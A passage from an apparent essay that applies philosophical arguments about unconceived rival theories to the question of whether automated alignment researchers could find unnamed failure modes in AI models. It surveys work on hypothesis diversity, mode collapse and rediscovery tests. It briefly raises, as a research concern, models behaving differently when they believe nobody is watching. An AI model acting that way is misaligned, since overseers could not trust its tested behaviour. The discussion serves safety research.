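The heredity example is less vulnerable to these objections than the relativity example, since Galton produced his rival theory only seven years after pangenesis. Whether a hypothesis would have seemed plausible beforehand also matters less to a safety team, because an undescribed fault in a deployed model can hurt people even if every expert would have dismissed it.

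### How far science relies on elimination

The new induction applies only to theories that scientists accepted by ruling out rivals, and Magnus thinks there are fewer of these than Stanford suggests. For example, astronomers have observed during eclipses that the sun's gravity bends starlight. Because the sun is a typical star, they can infer that other stars also bend light without having to rule out rival theories.

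Novick and Scholl argue that biologists never accepted pangenesis. Darwin was privately sure that the theory would one day return even if it was "stillborn". The critic George Henry Lewes admired its power to explain but objected that "all its elements are inferences". The Italian botanist Federico Delpino complained that it relied on several unknowns, including whether gemmules existed and whether they attracted one another. Both critics wanted a *vera causa*, or true cause. This standard requires evidence that a cause exists and can produce the effect, beyond how well it would explain that effect.

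Twentieth-century geneticists came closer to this standard. When a white-eyed female fruit fly mates with a red-eyed male, the daughters normally have red eyes and the sons white, but a few daughters have white eyes and a few sons red. In 1913 Calvin Bridges suggested that the mother's two X chromosomes sometimes fail to separate, so that some eggs receive both and others none. Under the microscope, the white-eyed daughters did have two X chromosomes and a Y. The exceptional flies had the same parents as the normal ones and differed only in where their X chromosomes came from. Bridges could therefore conclude that the X chromosome carries the eye-colour gene, without listing every other theory of heredity.

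Even this kind of evidence leaves some alternatives open. In 1944 Oswald Avery and colleagues reported that DNA from one strain of bacteria could permanently change another. Sceptics suspected that a trace of protein was responsible. Avery's group showed that an enzyme that destroys DNA stopped the effect, and later extracts contained no more than 0.02 percent protein. One critic then suggested that the DNA might merely be protecting an active protein. Novick and Scholl accept that such doubts never quite disappear, but point out that by this stage most of the remaining rival explanations involved contaminants, which chemists knew how to look for.

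Generalising from observations can fail too. Frost-Arnold notes that before 1911, physicists assumed that a metal's electrical resistance follows the same smooth rule at every temperature. Heike Kamerlingh Onnes then cooled mercury far enough to find that its resistance abruptly vanishes. The physicists had failed to realise that their measurements were unrepresentative, which is a different error from overlooking a rival theory while eliminating others.

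Alignment researchers can sometimes demonstrate a cause directly, as they did for refusals by removing one direction in a model's internal activity. But calling a model safe means claiming that it has no serious faults, and isolating one cause cannot prove that. A safety team has to rule out faults one by one or generalise from its tests to everyday use. The first approach may miss faults nobody has thought of, which is Stanford's problem, and the second may fail because the model behaves differently outside the tested conditions, as in Onnes's surprise. So even if Novick and Scholl are right about biology, their defence is of limited help in assessing safety.

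### How well the known parts are supported

Chakravartty (2007), in *What you don't know can't hurt you*, accepts that scientists usually fail to think of the theories that replace theirs, and finds this unsurprising. He argues that it should not worry us much, because what matters is how well the evidence supports particular parts of a theory, and the well-supported parts tend to survive.

His example is the aether. Augustin-Jean Fresnel believed in it when he worked out equations for how much light a surface reflects and how much it lets through. The same equations appear in James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic theory, which physicists kept after they gave up the aether.

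Stanford argues that defences of this kind win only a "pyrrhic" victory, because if we keep only fragments of our theories, we can no longer trust the theories as a whole. He also argues that we seem to need hindsight to identify which fragments deserved belief. Chakravartty answers that we can often identify them in advance, by asking which properties scientists understand well enough to manipulate systematically. Physicists held very different theories of the electron, but they all believed in negative charge and could use it in experiments. He adds that nobody in Darwin's day had such control over heredity, so a careful realist would not have been strongly committed to pangenesis.

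Fresnel's mistake about the aether did little harm to people who used his equations. Well-supported findings about a model are likewise worth keeping even if the theory behind them later changes. If researchers have shown repeatedly that a model refuses a certain kind of request under certain conditions, discovering a new failure mode elsewhere need not overturn that result. But a decision to deploy the model also depends on behaviour that nobody has examined, and an undescribed fault in a deployed model could do a great deal of harm.

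### Individuals and communities

Galton thought of an idea that Darwin had missed, and later biologists found what he and Weismann had missed. The philosophers Patrick Forber and Peter Godfrey-Smith therefore object that Stanford has shown only that individual scientists are bad at thinking of rival theories. A large community with enough time might still find them all.

Stanford replies that the range of serious theories seems too large and vague for any community to exhaust. Ruhmkorff argues that history does not show this. Scientists may be bad at thinking of rival theories, he says, but it does not follow that there is always a rival they have missed.

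Suppose a field has only four plausible theories and scientists accept them one after another, with the true one last. The first three generations each fail to conceive of the theory that replaces theirs, and the fourth has no theories left to miss. The record after three replacements would look the same if the field had four thousand plausible theories, so the fourth generation cannot tell from the record whether any rivals remain.

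Stanford's sample makes this worse because it consists of successive, conflicting theories about the same subject. At most one of them could have been right, so the rest were bound to count as failures. Ruhmkorff says that this reduces the effective sample size to one. Current theories can't correct this bias, because Stanford can't name an unconceived rival to any of them and his opponents can't prove that there is none.

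Ruhmkorff says that anyone who fully believes a theory because its rivals have been eliminated still needs some reason to think that other rivals are unlikely. He says defenders of science have not yet provided one, and he does not conclude that current theories are safe from unconceived rivals.

The possibility that only a few rival theories remain undiscovered is also less reassuring in alignment than in biology. Heredity did not change while biologists studied it, so each discovery left less to find. A new AI model can have faults that earlier models could not have, which would add to what is left to discover.

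### Does the argument prove too much?

Mizrahi, in *An Absurd Consequence of Stanford's New Induction over the History of Science*, applies Stanford's reasoning to philosophers. Past philosophers typically failed to think of serious objections to the theories they defended, so present philosophers probably do the same, and we should not believe their theories insofar as these seem defensible only because nobody has thought of the objections. But Stanford's view that we should not believe our best scientific theories is also a philosophical theory, so if his argument is good, we should not believe its conclusion.

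Fabio Sterpetti defends Stanford by arguing that the induction about philosophers undermines itself, since it is also philosophy, and that Stanford's argument is an attempt to draw an absurd conclusion from his opponents' assumptions. Mizrahi replies that he does not endorse the induction about philosophers and claims only that Stanford's followers must accept it. He also quotes Stanford calling his own argument "pure and simple" induction.

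Whoever is right, a safety team needs to know only whether its list is likely to have gaps, and it can do without Stanford's general doctrine about scientific belief. Evidence that philosophers also overlook things would make gaps seem more likely. Mizrahi makes the more damaging criticism that historical inductions of this kind usually rely on hand-picked cases instead of random samples. Given this and Ruhmkorff's point about sample size, the history is too weak a basis for estimating how often lists are incomplete. It does show that very able people can overlook a rival theory that a colleague will soon propose.

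### Has modern science become more conservative?

Godfrey-Smith also suggested that scientific communities are now much larger and better connected than in Darwin's time, and so better at finding alternatives. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, argues that three historical changes have made them worse at this.

Until the mid-nineteenth century, most scientists, including Darwin, were amateurs with private money or a patron. They could pursue ideas that their colleagues thought foolish. Once science became a profession, scientists' livelihoods depended on their colleagues' opinions. After the Second World War, governments began to fund research mainly through grant proposals that other experts review, so scientists now have to persuade a panel before they start. Large projects have also become more common. In these, junior researchers work on a senior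 scientist's programme, and a risky idea can endanger many careers.

Stanford's figures come mostly from American medicine. The median age at which PhD researchers first led a project funded by the National Institutes of Health rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Researchers under 40 received more than half of the competitive awards in 1980 but less than 17 percent in 2003. He also cites an experiment in which reviewers rated invented studies of conventional treatments above those of unorthodox ones, although the evidence was equally strong. In a survey at one cancer centre, 31.4 percent of graduate students and postdoctoral researchers said they had felt pressure to prove a mentor's hypothesis that their data did not support.

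Stanford acknowledges some weaknesses in this case. Scientists who fail to get grants will naturally complain that the system is too cautious, so he gives more weight to similar complaints from the administrators who run it. He admits it is hard to weigh these changes against the greater size and diversity of modern communities, and he thinks today's scientists are almost certainly better at testing and applying theories. His figures are also indirect. They show who receives money and what reviewers prefer, but not how many new theories each era produced, and longer training could explain some of the rise in age.

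Novick and Scholl's defence of biology does not depend on how this dispute turns out. If biologists insist on demonstrating causes directly, they have some protection against missed rival theories, even in a conservative community.

### Which causes AI researchers share

All the theorists in Stanford's sample were human, and there is no comparable record of AI theorists. The new induction therefore extends to AARs only if whatever made people miss rival theories also affects AARs. Stanford leaves that cause open, so we can't tell from his sample alone whether it does.

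One of the two causes Magnus suggests is that the human mind can consider only "a handful of possibilities at the most". This limit matters much less for automated alignment researchers, which can write down thousands of hypotheses and work through them. But limited memory does not explain why Darwin struggled with Galton's essay when he had it in front of him. He seems to have struggled because he read it in terms of his own theory. A language model that learned from human writing might have picked up similar habits of interpretation, or it might have different blind spots.

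Magnus follows the historian Thomas Kuhn on the second cause, which is that scientists make progress by sharing a framework of assumptions that they do not question all at once. Stopping to survey every alternative would be counterproductive even if it were possible. Agents that take their concepts, benchmarks and methods from existing alignment research would have much the same reason to work within its framework, because doing so would make them more productive.

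The pressures that Stanford describes in modern science apply only partly to automated alignment researchers (AARs). An AAR has no career to protect, so it can spend a week on an unpopular idea. However, somebody still decides which projects receive computing time, and that person may be as cautious as a grant panel.

Better communication could make things worse. Stanford cites models by Kevin Zollman in which scientists who share information faster agree sooner, but are more likely to settle on a mistaken view because they drop alternatives too early. Copies of an agent can share results almost instantly, so they may face the same risk. Godfrey-Smith put his hopes in large communities, but he warned that "not any multiplication of personnel would help here", which also applies to copies of an agent. Galton could correct Darwin because he thought about heredity differently. Darwin replied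 that he could not follow Galton's essay, and a thousand copies of Darwin might all have replied the same way.

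## How a language model proposes hypotheses and how much of the possible range it covers

Whether a thousand copies of a language model would all miss the same idea depends on how the model produces ideas. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the next token is drawn at random according to these probabilities. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole sentence.

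### What it means to say that a model cannot think of something

The standard calculation of token probabilities never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. A model therefore has some chance of producing almost any sentence, including a correct description of a failure mode that nobody has described. The same is true of a program that types random letters, so this doesn't show that the model is good at proposing hypotheses. When people say that a model cannot generate a hypothesis, they usually mean that it would do so too rarely to matter.

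Suppose a hypothesis has probability p of appearing in one sample, counting every wording that would express it. The chance that it appears at least once in n independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model has probability p of producing a particular hypothesis in each sample, it needs about 3/p samples for a 95 percent chance of producing it at least once. When p is one in a million, that is about three million samples, which a large laboratory could produce if the answers are short. If p were one in a trillion, the laboratory would need about three trillion.

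Common sampling settings make rare ideas even rarer. A "temperature" below 1 makes unlikely tokens less probable relative to likely ones. At a temperature of 0.6, a token that starts out 100 times less probable than the most likely token becomes about 2,150 times less probable. Another setting, top-p, keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up, say, 95 percent of the probability and gives all the others a probability of zero, which makes some sentences impossible to generate.

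The prompt also matters, because p depends on everything the model has read so far in the conversation. An AAR reads the results of its last experiment before it proposes the next hypothesis, so one odd measurement could make a very improbable idea obvious. This is a good reason to expect more from an agent that runs experiments than from a model that only lists hypotheses.

A correct hypothesis is useful only if someone or something can identify it. If a model generates a correct hypothesis once in a million samples, three million samples would contain about three on average. A screening program that accepts 90 percent of correct hypotheses and 1 percent of incorrect ones would keep most of those three, along with about 30,000 incorrect ones. A person would then have to read about 11,000 hypotheses for each correct one.

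Recognizing a true hypothesis is much easier when a program can look up the answer. *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026) uses hypotheses about the settings of small neural networks, each claiming that changing one setting has a larger or smaller effect when another has a certain value. One benchmark covers 30,000 combinations of settings, each trained five times, so a table already shows whether each hypothesis is true. A panel of other models rates how likely every possible claim is, and the study counts the true hypotheses that the panel rated unlikely. The paper reports that selection raised the share of true hypotheses beyond what the panel's ratings predicted, but no comparable table of answers exists for unnamed failure modes.

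A few percent of the new ideas a model proposes can be useful. *Beyond Noise* (2026) had models invent scientific concepts in three technical fields, and classed 4.7 percent of 32,400 results as creative synthesis rather than groundless fabrication. At that rate, a reviewer would discard about twenty concepts for each one worth keeping. But the models produced these concepts fairly readily, so the rate is weak evidence about ideas they hardly ever produce.

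### How post-training narrows the range

A base model, which has only been pretrained, roughly reproduces the variety of its training text. Post-training then shifts probability towards answers that human raters prefer or that score well on tasks. This can cause mode collapse, in which the model keeps giving a few typical answers even when many different ones are valid.

*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) measured how varied models' stories are when they begin with "Once upon a time". It used entropy, which is zero if a model always tells the same kind of story and rises as the model spreads its output more evenly over more kinds. Models trained to follow instructions scored far lower than their base models, even when they brainstormed first or were told to write several varied stories at once. The larger instruction-following models were usually less varied than the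 smaller ones, so scale alone may not solve the problem.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that mode collapse is not inevitable. Depending on the model and the dataset, output can be more varied than the human text it should resemble, and further training can correct either too little or too much variety. The paper also cites evidence that different model families lose variety at different stages of post-training.

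These studies mostly concern creative writing, and a model that tells monotonous stories could still propose varied hypotheses. But if post-training did make an unusual hypothesis a hundred times less probable, finding it would take a hundred times as many samples.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities or bring out old ones?

Much post-training is now reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can grade, such as mathematics problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives the model new abilities or only makes it better at using the ones it already had.

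Researchers usually test a model's range with pass@k, the share of problems it solves at least once in k attempts. In 2025 Yue and colleagues found that standard reinforcement learning often improves pass@1 without expanding the set of problems the model can solve in a very large number of attempts, and sometimes shrinks that set. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) summarises that result and offers an explanation. If every attempt at a problem fails, there is no success to reinforce, so the model learns nothing from the problems that most require a new approach. The paper argues that a well-chosen sequence of training problems can overcome this.

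ProRL, another 2025 study, reached a more optimistic conclusion than Yue and colleagues. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), ProRL argued that a model trained with reinforcement learning for long enough can solve some problems that its base model fails even after many attempts.

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied where the improvement comes from. They trained a small base model, Qwen3-4B, by reinforcement learning, which raised its pass@1 from 10.0 to 19.3 percent on 120 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They then had the base model write the solutions, but substituted the trained model's most likely token wherever it differed from the base model's. This changed about 4 percent of the tokens and recovered 90.5 percent of the improvement. Just making the base model begin with "Alright",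 as the trained model usually does, recovered 35 percent.

So the base model could do most of the steps in a solution, but rarely made the few choices that led to a correct answer. That supports Yue and colleagues' side of the dispute. But Zhang and colleagues also tried simply making the base model's likely answers even likelier, and this did not consistently improve results on these problems. The test is not decisive, because their sampling method left more answers unfinished, but it suggests that reinforcement learning does more than this.

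The trained model's attempts had also become less varied. In 16 attempts at a problem, the base model used 15.6 different openings on average and the trained model used 3.2. With 256 attempts per problem, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5 percent of the problems and the trained model solved 61.4 percent, although each attempt by the mixture took more compute because both models had to run. Some solutions had apparently become too unlikely for the trained model to find in 256 attempts.

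This dispute is partly about what counts as a problem the base model "could already" solve. If it would succeed once in ten million attempts, it could solve the problem only in the sense that the random typist could. Training that raises the chance to one in ten makes a practical difference, whether or not we call the ability new. The more important point for AARs is that reinforcement learning needs a score, which a newly proposed failure mode does not have.

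### A test in which every valid hypothesis is known

Measuring how much of the possible range a model covers requires knowing the whole range. In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) built three kinds of puzzle small enough for a program to list every hypothesis that fits the evidence. They then asked seven models for as many hypotheses as the list contained.

The first puzzle is about cause and effect in a network of points joined by arrows, with no loops. The model sees which points change when somebody disturbs one of them, and it has to propose networks that would produce all the recorded changes. For example, if disturbing A changes both B and C, A might act on each of them directly, or it might act on B, which then acts on C. The hardest version has six points.

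In the block puzzle, the model gets a top view of a grid that shows which squares are occupied. It has to propose arrangements of blocks that match this view, with no block floating. If three squares are occupied and each stack can be up to three blocks high, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 valid answers, as in the hardest version.

The last puzzle is a simplified version of genetics. The evidence shows whether each of two parents has a trait and whether their offspring has it. The model proposes logical rules, such as "the offspring has the trait if both parents do".

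If a model makes N proposals and the full list contains H valid hypotheses, the three scores are:

- Validity = (proposals that fit the evidence) / N
- Uniqueness = (proposals that differ from every earlier proposal) / N
- Recovery = (proposals that fit the evidence and differ from every earlier proposal) / H

Suppose there are ten valid hypotheses and a model makes ten proposals. Eight fit the evidence, but three of those repeat earlier proposals. The other two are wrong but new. Validity is then 0.8, uniqueness 0.7 and recovery 0.5. An ordinary test of correctness would measure only validity.

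The table gives recovery on the hardest version of each puzzle, in percent.

| Model | Causal networks | Block structures | Genetic rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5 | 99.2 | 98.8 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.2 | 95.1 | 47.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79.5 | 85.2 | 36.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 51.1 | 48.7 | 23.8 |
| GPT-4o | 6.7 | 14.3 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.3 | 6.0 | 11.0 |

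Chen, Lin and colleagues attribute falling recovery to mode collapse, in which a model keeps repeating the same proposals. That fits GPT-4o, since 73 percent of its proposals on the hardest causal puzzle fitted the evidence but only 23 percent were unique. It fits Claude Opus 4 less well. On the same puzzle, 90 percent of its proposals were unique but only 59 percent fitted the evidence, so its main problem was making mistakes.

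The best scores on the first two puzzles are higher than random sampling would produce. A program that picked at random from 27 valid structures, without tracking its earlier picks, would find only about 64 percent of them in 27 tries. HypoSpace gives the model a history of its earlier proposals, and the strongest models evidently used it to avoid repeating themselves. An AAR that keeps a record of its hypotheses could do the same.

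Models that recovered more also tended to write more. The four models that recovered at least 79 percent on both of these puzzles averaged between 1.3 and 2.5 million tokens per run, while the other three averaged less than 0.4 million. Some of the difference between models may reflect how long they worked on the problem, which a laboratory can change by paying for more computing time.

The genetic puzzle's scoring complicates what looks like the strongest evidence of poor coverage. The scoring program would count "both parents have the trait" and "it is false that either parent lacks the trait" as two hypotheses, even though they always give the same prediction. If we count rules that always agree as one, only 16 rules are possible for two yes-or-no inputs. A model can therefore lose marks for not restating a rule in enough ways, which matters much less than missing a rule that gives different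 predictions.

The seven models date from May 2024 to August 2025, so the scores describe systems more than a year old. The 2026 version of *HypoSpace*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, adds case studies based on real problems. It reports the same pattern in leading models, where validity is high but uniqueness and recovery fall as the number of valid hypotheses grows. It also finds that a different sampling method partly helps.

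A more basic limit is that HypoSpace gives the model the vocabulary for its hypotheses. Every valid answer is an arrangement of arrows, blocks or logical operators that the researchers chose in advance. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) points out that benchmarks with predefined targets cannot credit a well-supported hypothesis that falls outside them. HypoSpace can show that a model misses hypotheses within a range people have already defined, but a perfect score would not show that the model could propose hypotheses outside that range.

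Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues describe this difference in their 2025 survey, *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation*, using terms from Margaret Boden, a philosopher of creativity. Combinatorial creativity joins existing ideas, exploratory creativity searches systematically within a given space of ideas, and transformational creativity changes the space itself. HypoSpace tests exploratory creativity, whereas hypothesizing a failure mode that requires a new concept would take transformational creativity. Shahhosseini and colleagues judged transformational creativity "still elusive" for language models. This was an informed opinion rather than a measurement, because they classified methods by what each could be expected to produce.

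### Hypotheses about real scientific puzzles

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on real research, without a complete list of possible hypotheses. The researchers collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and used a model to extract the background, the puzzle and the proposed hypotheses from each one. They then gave 26 models only the background and the puzzle and asked for hypotheses.

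Each paper's authors received five of the results and rated each for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and how favourably they would view adopting it. 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. The researchers chose preprint servers whose papers are mostly missing from common training collections, and removed background text that revealed the human hypotheses.

To compare the range of ideas, the researchers converted each hypothesis into a point in a mathematical space where similar texts lie close together. The 19 models that answered directly clustered in a narrow region, while those that reasoned first ranged wider. The results were inconclusive on whether humans range wider than the reasoning models. The researchers also found no evidence that models from the same company propose more similar ideas than models from different companies, so just adding a competitor's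 model may not widen a search.

People and models differed most clearly in how often they proposed null hypotheses, which claim that there is no effect, relationship or difference. People seldom proposed them, and every model, including agents that could search the web, did so even less often. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the models' training text, which contains few such claims because scientists often leave negative results unpublished.

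That explanation is plausible, but the comparison was uneven. The prompt required hypotheses to be "relevant, publishable, novel, and feasible", and a model could reasonably take "publishable" to mean that it should avoid predicting no effect. The human hypotheses came from finished papers and may have been written after the results were known, whereas the models had no results to work from.

If the reluctance is real, it matters for alignment because many safety worries are null hypotheses, such as "This training has no effect on what the model does when it believes nobody is watching." An agent that mostly proposes effects might be slow to suspect that a safeguard does nothing.

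The study also tested whether models can pick out good hypotheses. Three models rated the same ideas as the scientists, and the correlation between their ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35, where 1 means perfect agreement. The models scored nearly every idea somewhat above the middle of the scale. Most other automated measures of novelty did no better than chance at telling which of two ideas a scientist had rated as more novel.

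Training a model on the scientists' ratings made it better at picking the more novel of two biology hypotheses, which it did 69 percent of the time. The researchers calculated that two reviewers of the same conference submissions agree about which is better 61 percent of the time, but this is a rough comparison because the tasks differ.

Nobody tested the hypotheses, so the ratings are an imperfect guide to which ones are true. Scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own, and rated them more probable and less novel. Their willingness to adopt an idea depended more on how probable it seemed than on how novel it was. A program trained to match their ratings may learn to reject an unfamiliar idea that is right.

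All 26 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the word "contemporary" in the title needs qualifying. Five were reasoning models (DeepSeek-R1 and four from OpenAI's o1 and o3 era), and the rest included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and several very small models. The reasoning models proposed a wider range of hypotheses than the others, so newer ones may do better. The shortage of null hypotheses might last longer if it comes from gaps in the training text, because longer reasoning does not supply results that scientists never published.

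### What more copies can and cannot correct

Bao and colleagues also built a simulation of a field in which many studies share the same AI tools. Each study's estimate is the true value plus a bias common to all studies and a random error. The random errors are partly correlated, because studies that use the same model tend to go wrong in the same way. If B is the common bias, σ² the variance of a single study's random error, ρ the correlation between errors and n the number of studies, then the average squared error of the pooled result is

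B² + σ²ρ + σ²(1 − ρ)/n

Adding more studies shrinks only the last term and leaves the common bias B unchanged. n correlated studies reduce random error as much as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, where ρ is the correlation between studies. With a correlation of 0.2, ten studies are equivalent to about 3.6 independent ones, and a million are equivalent to about five.

In the simulation, knowledge first rises and then falls as a field relies more on AI, so a mix of people and AI produces the most knowledge. This follows largely from the researchers' assumption that more AI use raises the common bias, the correlation and the suppression of null results. They present the model as proof that such harm is possible, not as an estimate of its size. Nobody has measured the correlation for automated alignment researchers.

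They also found that the share of papers in medicine and social science that report no null claims had been falling, but began to rise after ChatGPT was released in late 2022. The timing fits their account but does not show that AI caused the change.

The formula applies most directly to questions where many agents' answers are averaged, such as how often a model deceives its users. In a search for new failure modes, only one agent has to find the right hypothesis, so adding copies that sample at random does help. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of finding it, three million copies have a good chance between them. But if an assumption they all share lowers each copy's chance to one in a trillion, three million copies have about three chances in a million.

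### Could a machine escape human habits of thought?

Spelda and Stritecky make the best case for optimism in *What Can Artificial Intelligence Do for Scientific Realism?* They accept that people overlook rival theories, but think that machines could help. They note that the scientists who overlooked rival theories in Kyle Stanford's history were all human, and argue that any scientific method elaborates "human cognitive defaults", the ways of thinking that come naturally to us. A machine that learned directly from observations might lack those defaults and so produce possibilities that no human would conceive.

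A generative adversarial network consists of two competing neural networks. One turns random noise into artificial observations, and the other tries to tell these from real ones. As both networks improve, the artificial observations become harder to distinguish from real ones without being mere copies. Scientists can inspect the artificial observations for possibilities they had overlooked.

Spelda and Stritecky acknowledge that these networks always suffer from some mode collapse, and that people must try different versions to reach the regions that one version misses. Their examples also have a problem. In one, a network learned to produce maps of how matter in the universe bends light. Its training maps came from simulations based on the standard cosmological theory, so the new maps show what that theory allows. They may include patterns nobody had looked at, but they don't offer an alternative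 to the theory.

The argument is weaker still for language models. Spelda and Stritecky say that older discovery programs, which expressed their results in scientists' existing formalisms, leaned towards human defaults. By that standard, a language model trained on human writing and human ratings is closer to the older programs than to a network that learns from raw observations.

A language model can do more than repeat human thoughts. It can combine ideas from more fields than any one person knows, and reinforcement learning can reward a method that works even if no human has ever used it. But the model learns human concepts in training, so a lack of those concepts can't be the reason to expect it to escape human blind spots.

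In *Strong Novelty Regained*, Champion describes two other philosophers who are more pessimistic about machine learning in general. Emanuele Ratti argues that biologists use existing concepts to label a program's training data and interpret its results, so the program cannot change those concepts. Florian Boge thinks that machine learning may discover patterns in very unfamiliar areas, but that people will rarely have enough theory to understand them.

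Champion replies that labelling a phenomenon is different from understanding it. To train a neural network to predict where earthquake aftershocks would occur, researchers had to label places as having aftershocks or not, but the labels did not tell them what causes the pattern. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the network scored 0.849, against 0.583 for existing theory. The researchers then looked at where it predicted aftershocks and identified three physical quantities that explained nearly all the variation in its predictions.

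She also argues that changing a concept is only one way for a discovery to be strongly novel. It might overturn a belief, or greatly reduce uncertainty about which ideas are worth pursuing, as the aftershock network did. A program might also learn from data with little help from existing theory about the phenomenon. Finding an unnamed failure mode is closest to what she calls eliminating "deep ignorance". People are deeply ignorant of a truth if they don't believe it, disbelieve it or suspend judgement about it, because it has never occurred to them.

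Her example is a 2024 study by Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan of why judges jail some defendants before trial and release others. They trained a program to predict the decisions, partly from police photographs, and then used it to alter artificial faces so that the predicted chance of detention rose or fell. People with no special expertise compared the faces and described what had changed. They noticed that the program predicted a lower chance of detention for defendants who looked well-groomed or "heavy-faced", two features earlier research had not identified. Controlling for all the previously known features only modestly reduced the program's power to predict decisions, so it had found something new.

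The program detected a pattern in data and people named it, so the program didn't need to have a new concept or put its finding into words. An AAR could use the same method on another model by training a program to predict when that model misbehaves, then looking for features that nobody had listed. The agent's habits of thought would affect this search less than they affect a list of hypotheses it writes from memory. But Ludwig and Mullainathan had a record of every judge's decision for the program to predict. Such a program would have no data to learn from if no one had yet recorded a failure as a failure, under any description.

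## What rediscovery tests and new mathematical results show about going beyond training

To test whether a language model can reach ideas it has never read, researchers can train it only on text from before a certain date and check whether it arrives at ideas that people had later. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has suggested a cut-off of 1911 to see whether a model could produce general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

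### Models trained on old text

According to *Talkie*, Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford trained the Talkie model on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They say it is the largest model of this kind that they know of. Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein’s Relativity?* describes how they compared it with a "modern twin" and gave it programming tests.

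Talkie's training text contained no Python, a programming language from the 1990s. After seeing a few examples in its prompt, it could write some very simple programs. Given a program that encodes a message by shifting each letter, it produced the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This goes beyond anything in its training text, but it got the notation from the examples and the goal from the problem.

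Testing Talkie cannot settle the question in Machine Heart's title. Einstein published both theories of relativity well before 1931, so Talkie's training text almost certainly discusses them.

Michael Hla's experiment, Machina Mirabilis, has a more suitable cut-off. *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla gave it observations from landmark experiments and reported glimpses of the right intuition, such as a statement that light consists of definite quantities of energy, but he considered the model too small to reason properly. Nineteenth-century books discuss the old theory that light is a stream of particles, so the model may have been adapting a familiar idea. In 1905, Einstein also specified how much energy each quantity carries, which experimenters could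 test.

### Keeping later ideas out

A model that seems to rediscover an idea may have been trained on text that contains it. Later text can get into a training set of old books because old books often come with later prefaces and footnotes, and because library catalogues contain wrong dates. An early version of Talkie had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leakage with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. One test scores how improbable a description of each event is under the model, and another asks the model about the event. If it answers correctly about an event after its cut-off, later text has probably leaked into its training data. As expected, the improbability scores of historical models rise around their cut-off dates. But a check based on events could easily miss a leaked idea. For example,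 training data that contains nothing about the First World War might still include a footnote about curved space written after the cut-off.

A model may also know too little about the years just before its cut-off. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tested a model of classical Chinese on histories that narrate events year by year. The text became gradually harder for the model to predict, starting before 1840. One reason is that the court chronicles for the years after 1820 were not compiled until 1856. A physics model with a 1911 cut-off could have a similar gap. If it failed to find general relativity, the reason might be that it lacked recent evidence Einstein knew from conversations and letters.

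### How much the prompt gives away

A prompt can supply much of a discovery by selecting the relevant evidence. Suppose the physics literature describes 1,000 experiments and a new theory depends on noticing that three of them belong together. There are about 166 million ways to choose three. An examiner who asks a model to explain the right three has already done that search for it, using knowledge of the answer. A fairer test would let the model request experiments and have people supply any result that was obtainable at the time. Even that test, like HypoSpace, could not credit a sound theory that nobody has thought of yet.

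To keep models from relying on old training text, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues disguise known discoveries in *AInstein* as puzzles without their field's technical terms. This stops a model from matching a name to a solution, but the model may still recognise the solution, and the person who wrote the puzzle already knew which question to ask.

*InquiTree* (2026) tests current models on research tasks built from 30 scientific papers, and compares their performance on papers from before and after each model's training cut-off. The models did worse on the later papers. *InquiTree* concludes that they are good at retrieving and combining knowledge but cannot yet generalise well enough to lead scientific research. This is evidence against relying on automated alignment researchers for new ideas, although some of the cut-off dates are estimates. The models might also do worse on later papers because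 they lack recent background knowledge that the human authors had.

*The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) argues that failures of this kind are inevitable under certain conditions, because formal limits confine a model to the information in its training data. A model cannot know the result of an experiment nobody has run, unless the result follows from something it does know. But existing knowledge has many consequences that nobody has noticed. Mathematics consists largely of such consequences, and in 2026 AI systems proved some that contradicted what experts believed.

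### Two hypotheses that computer scientists relied on

The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The all-pairs shortest paths problem is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points. The textbook methods take about n² steps for the first and n³ for the second. After decades without much improvement, computer scientists adopted the hypotheses that no method for either problem has a smaller exponent, and used them to argue that many other problems are hard too.

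Both hypotheses are false. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) give methods that solve 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and APSP in about n^2.9995 steps in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*. For a list of a million numbers, the smaller 3SUM exponent would save only about 1 percent of the steps, and the method's enormous fixed overhead would outweigh that saving. But any improvement in the exponent is enough to refute the hypotheses and the arguments that relied on them.

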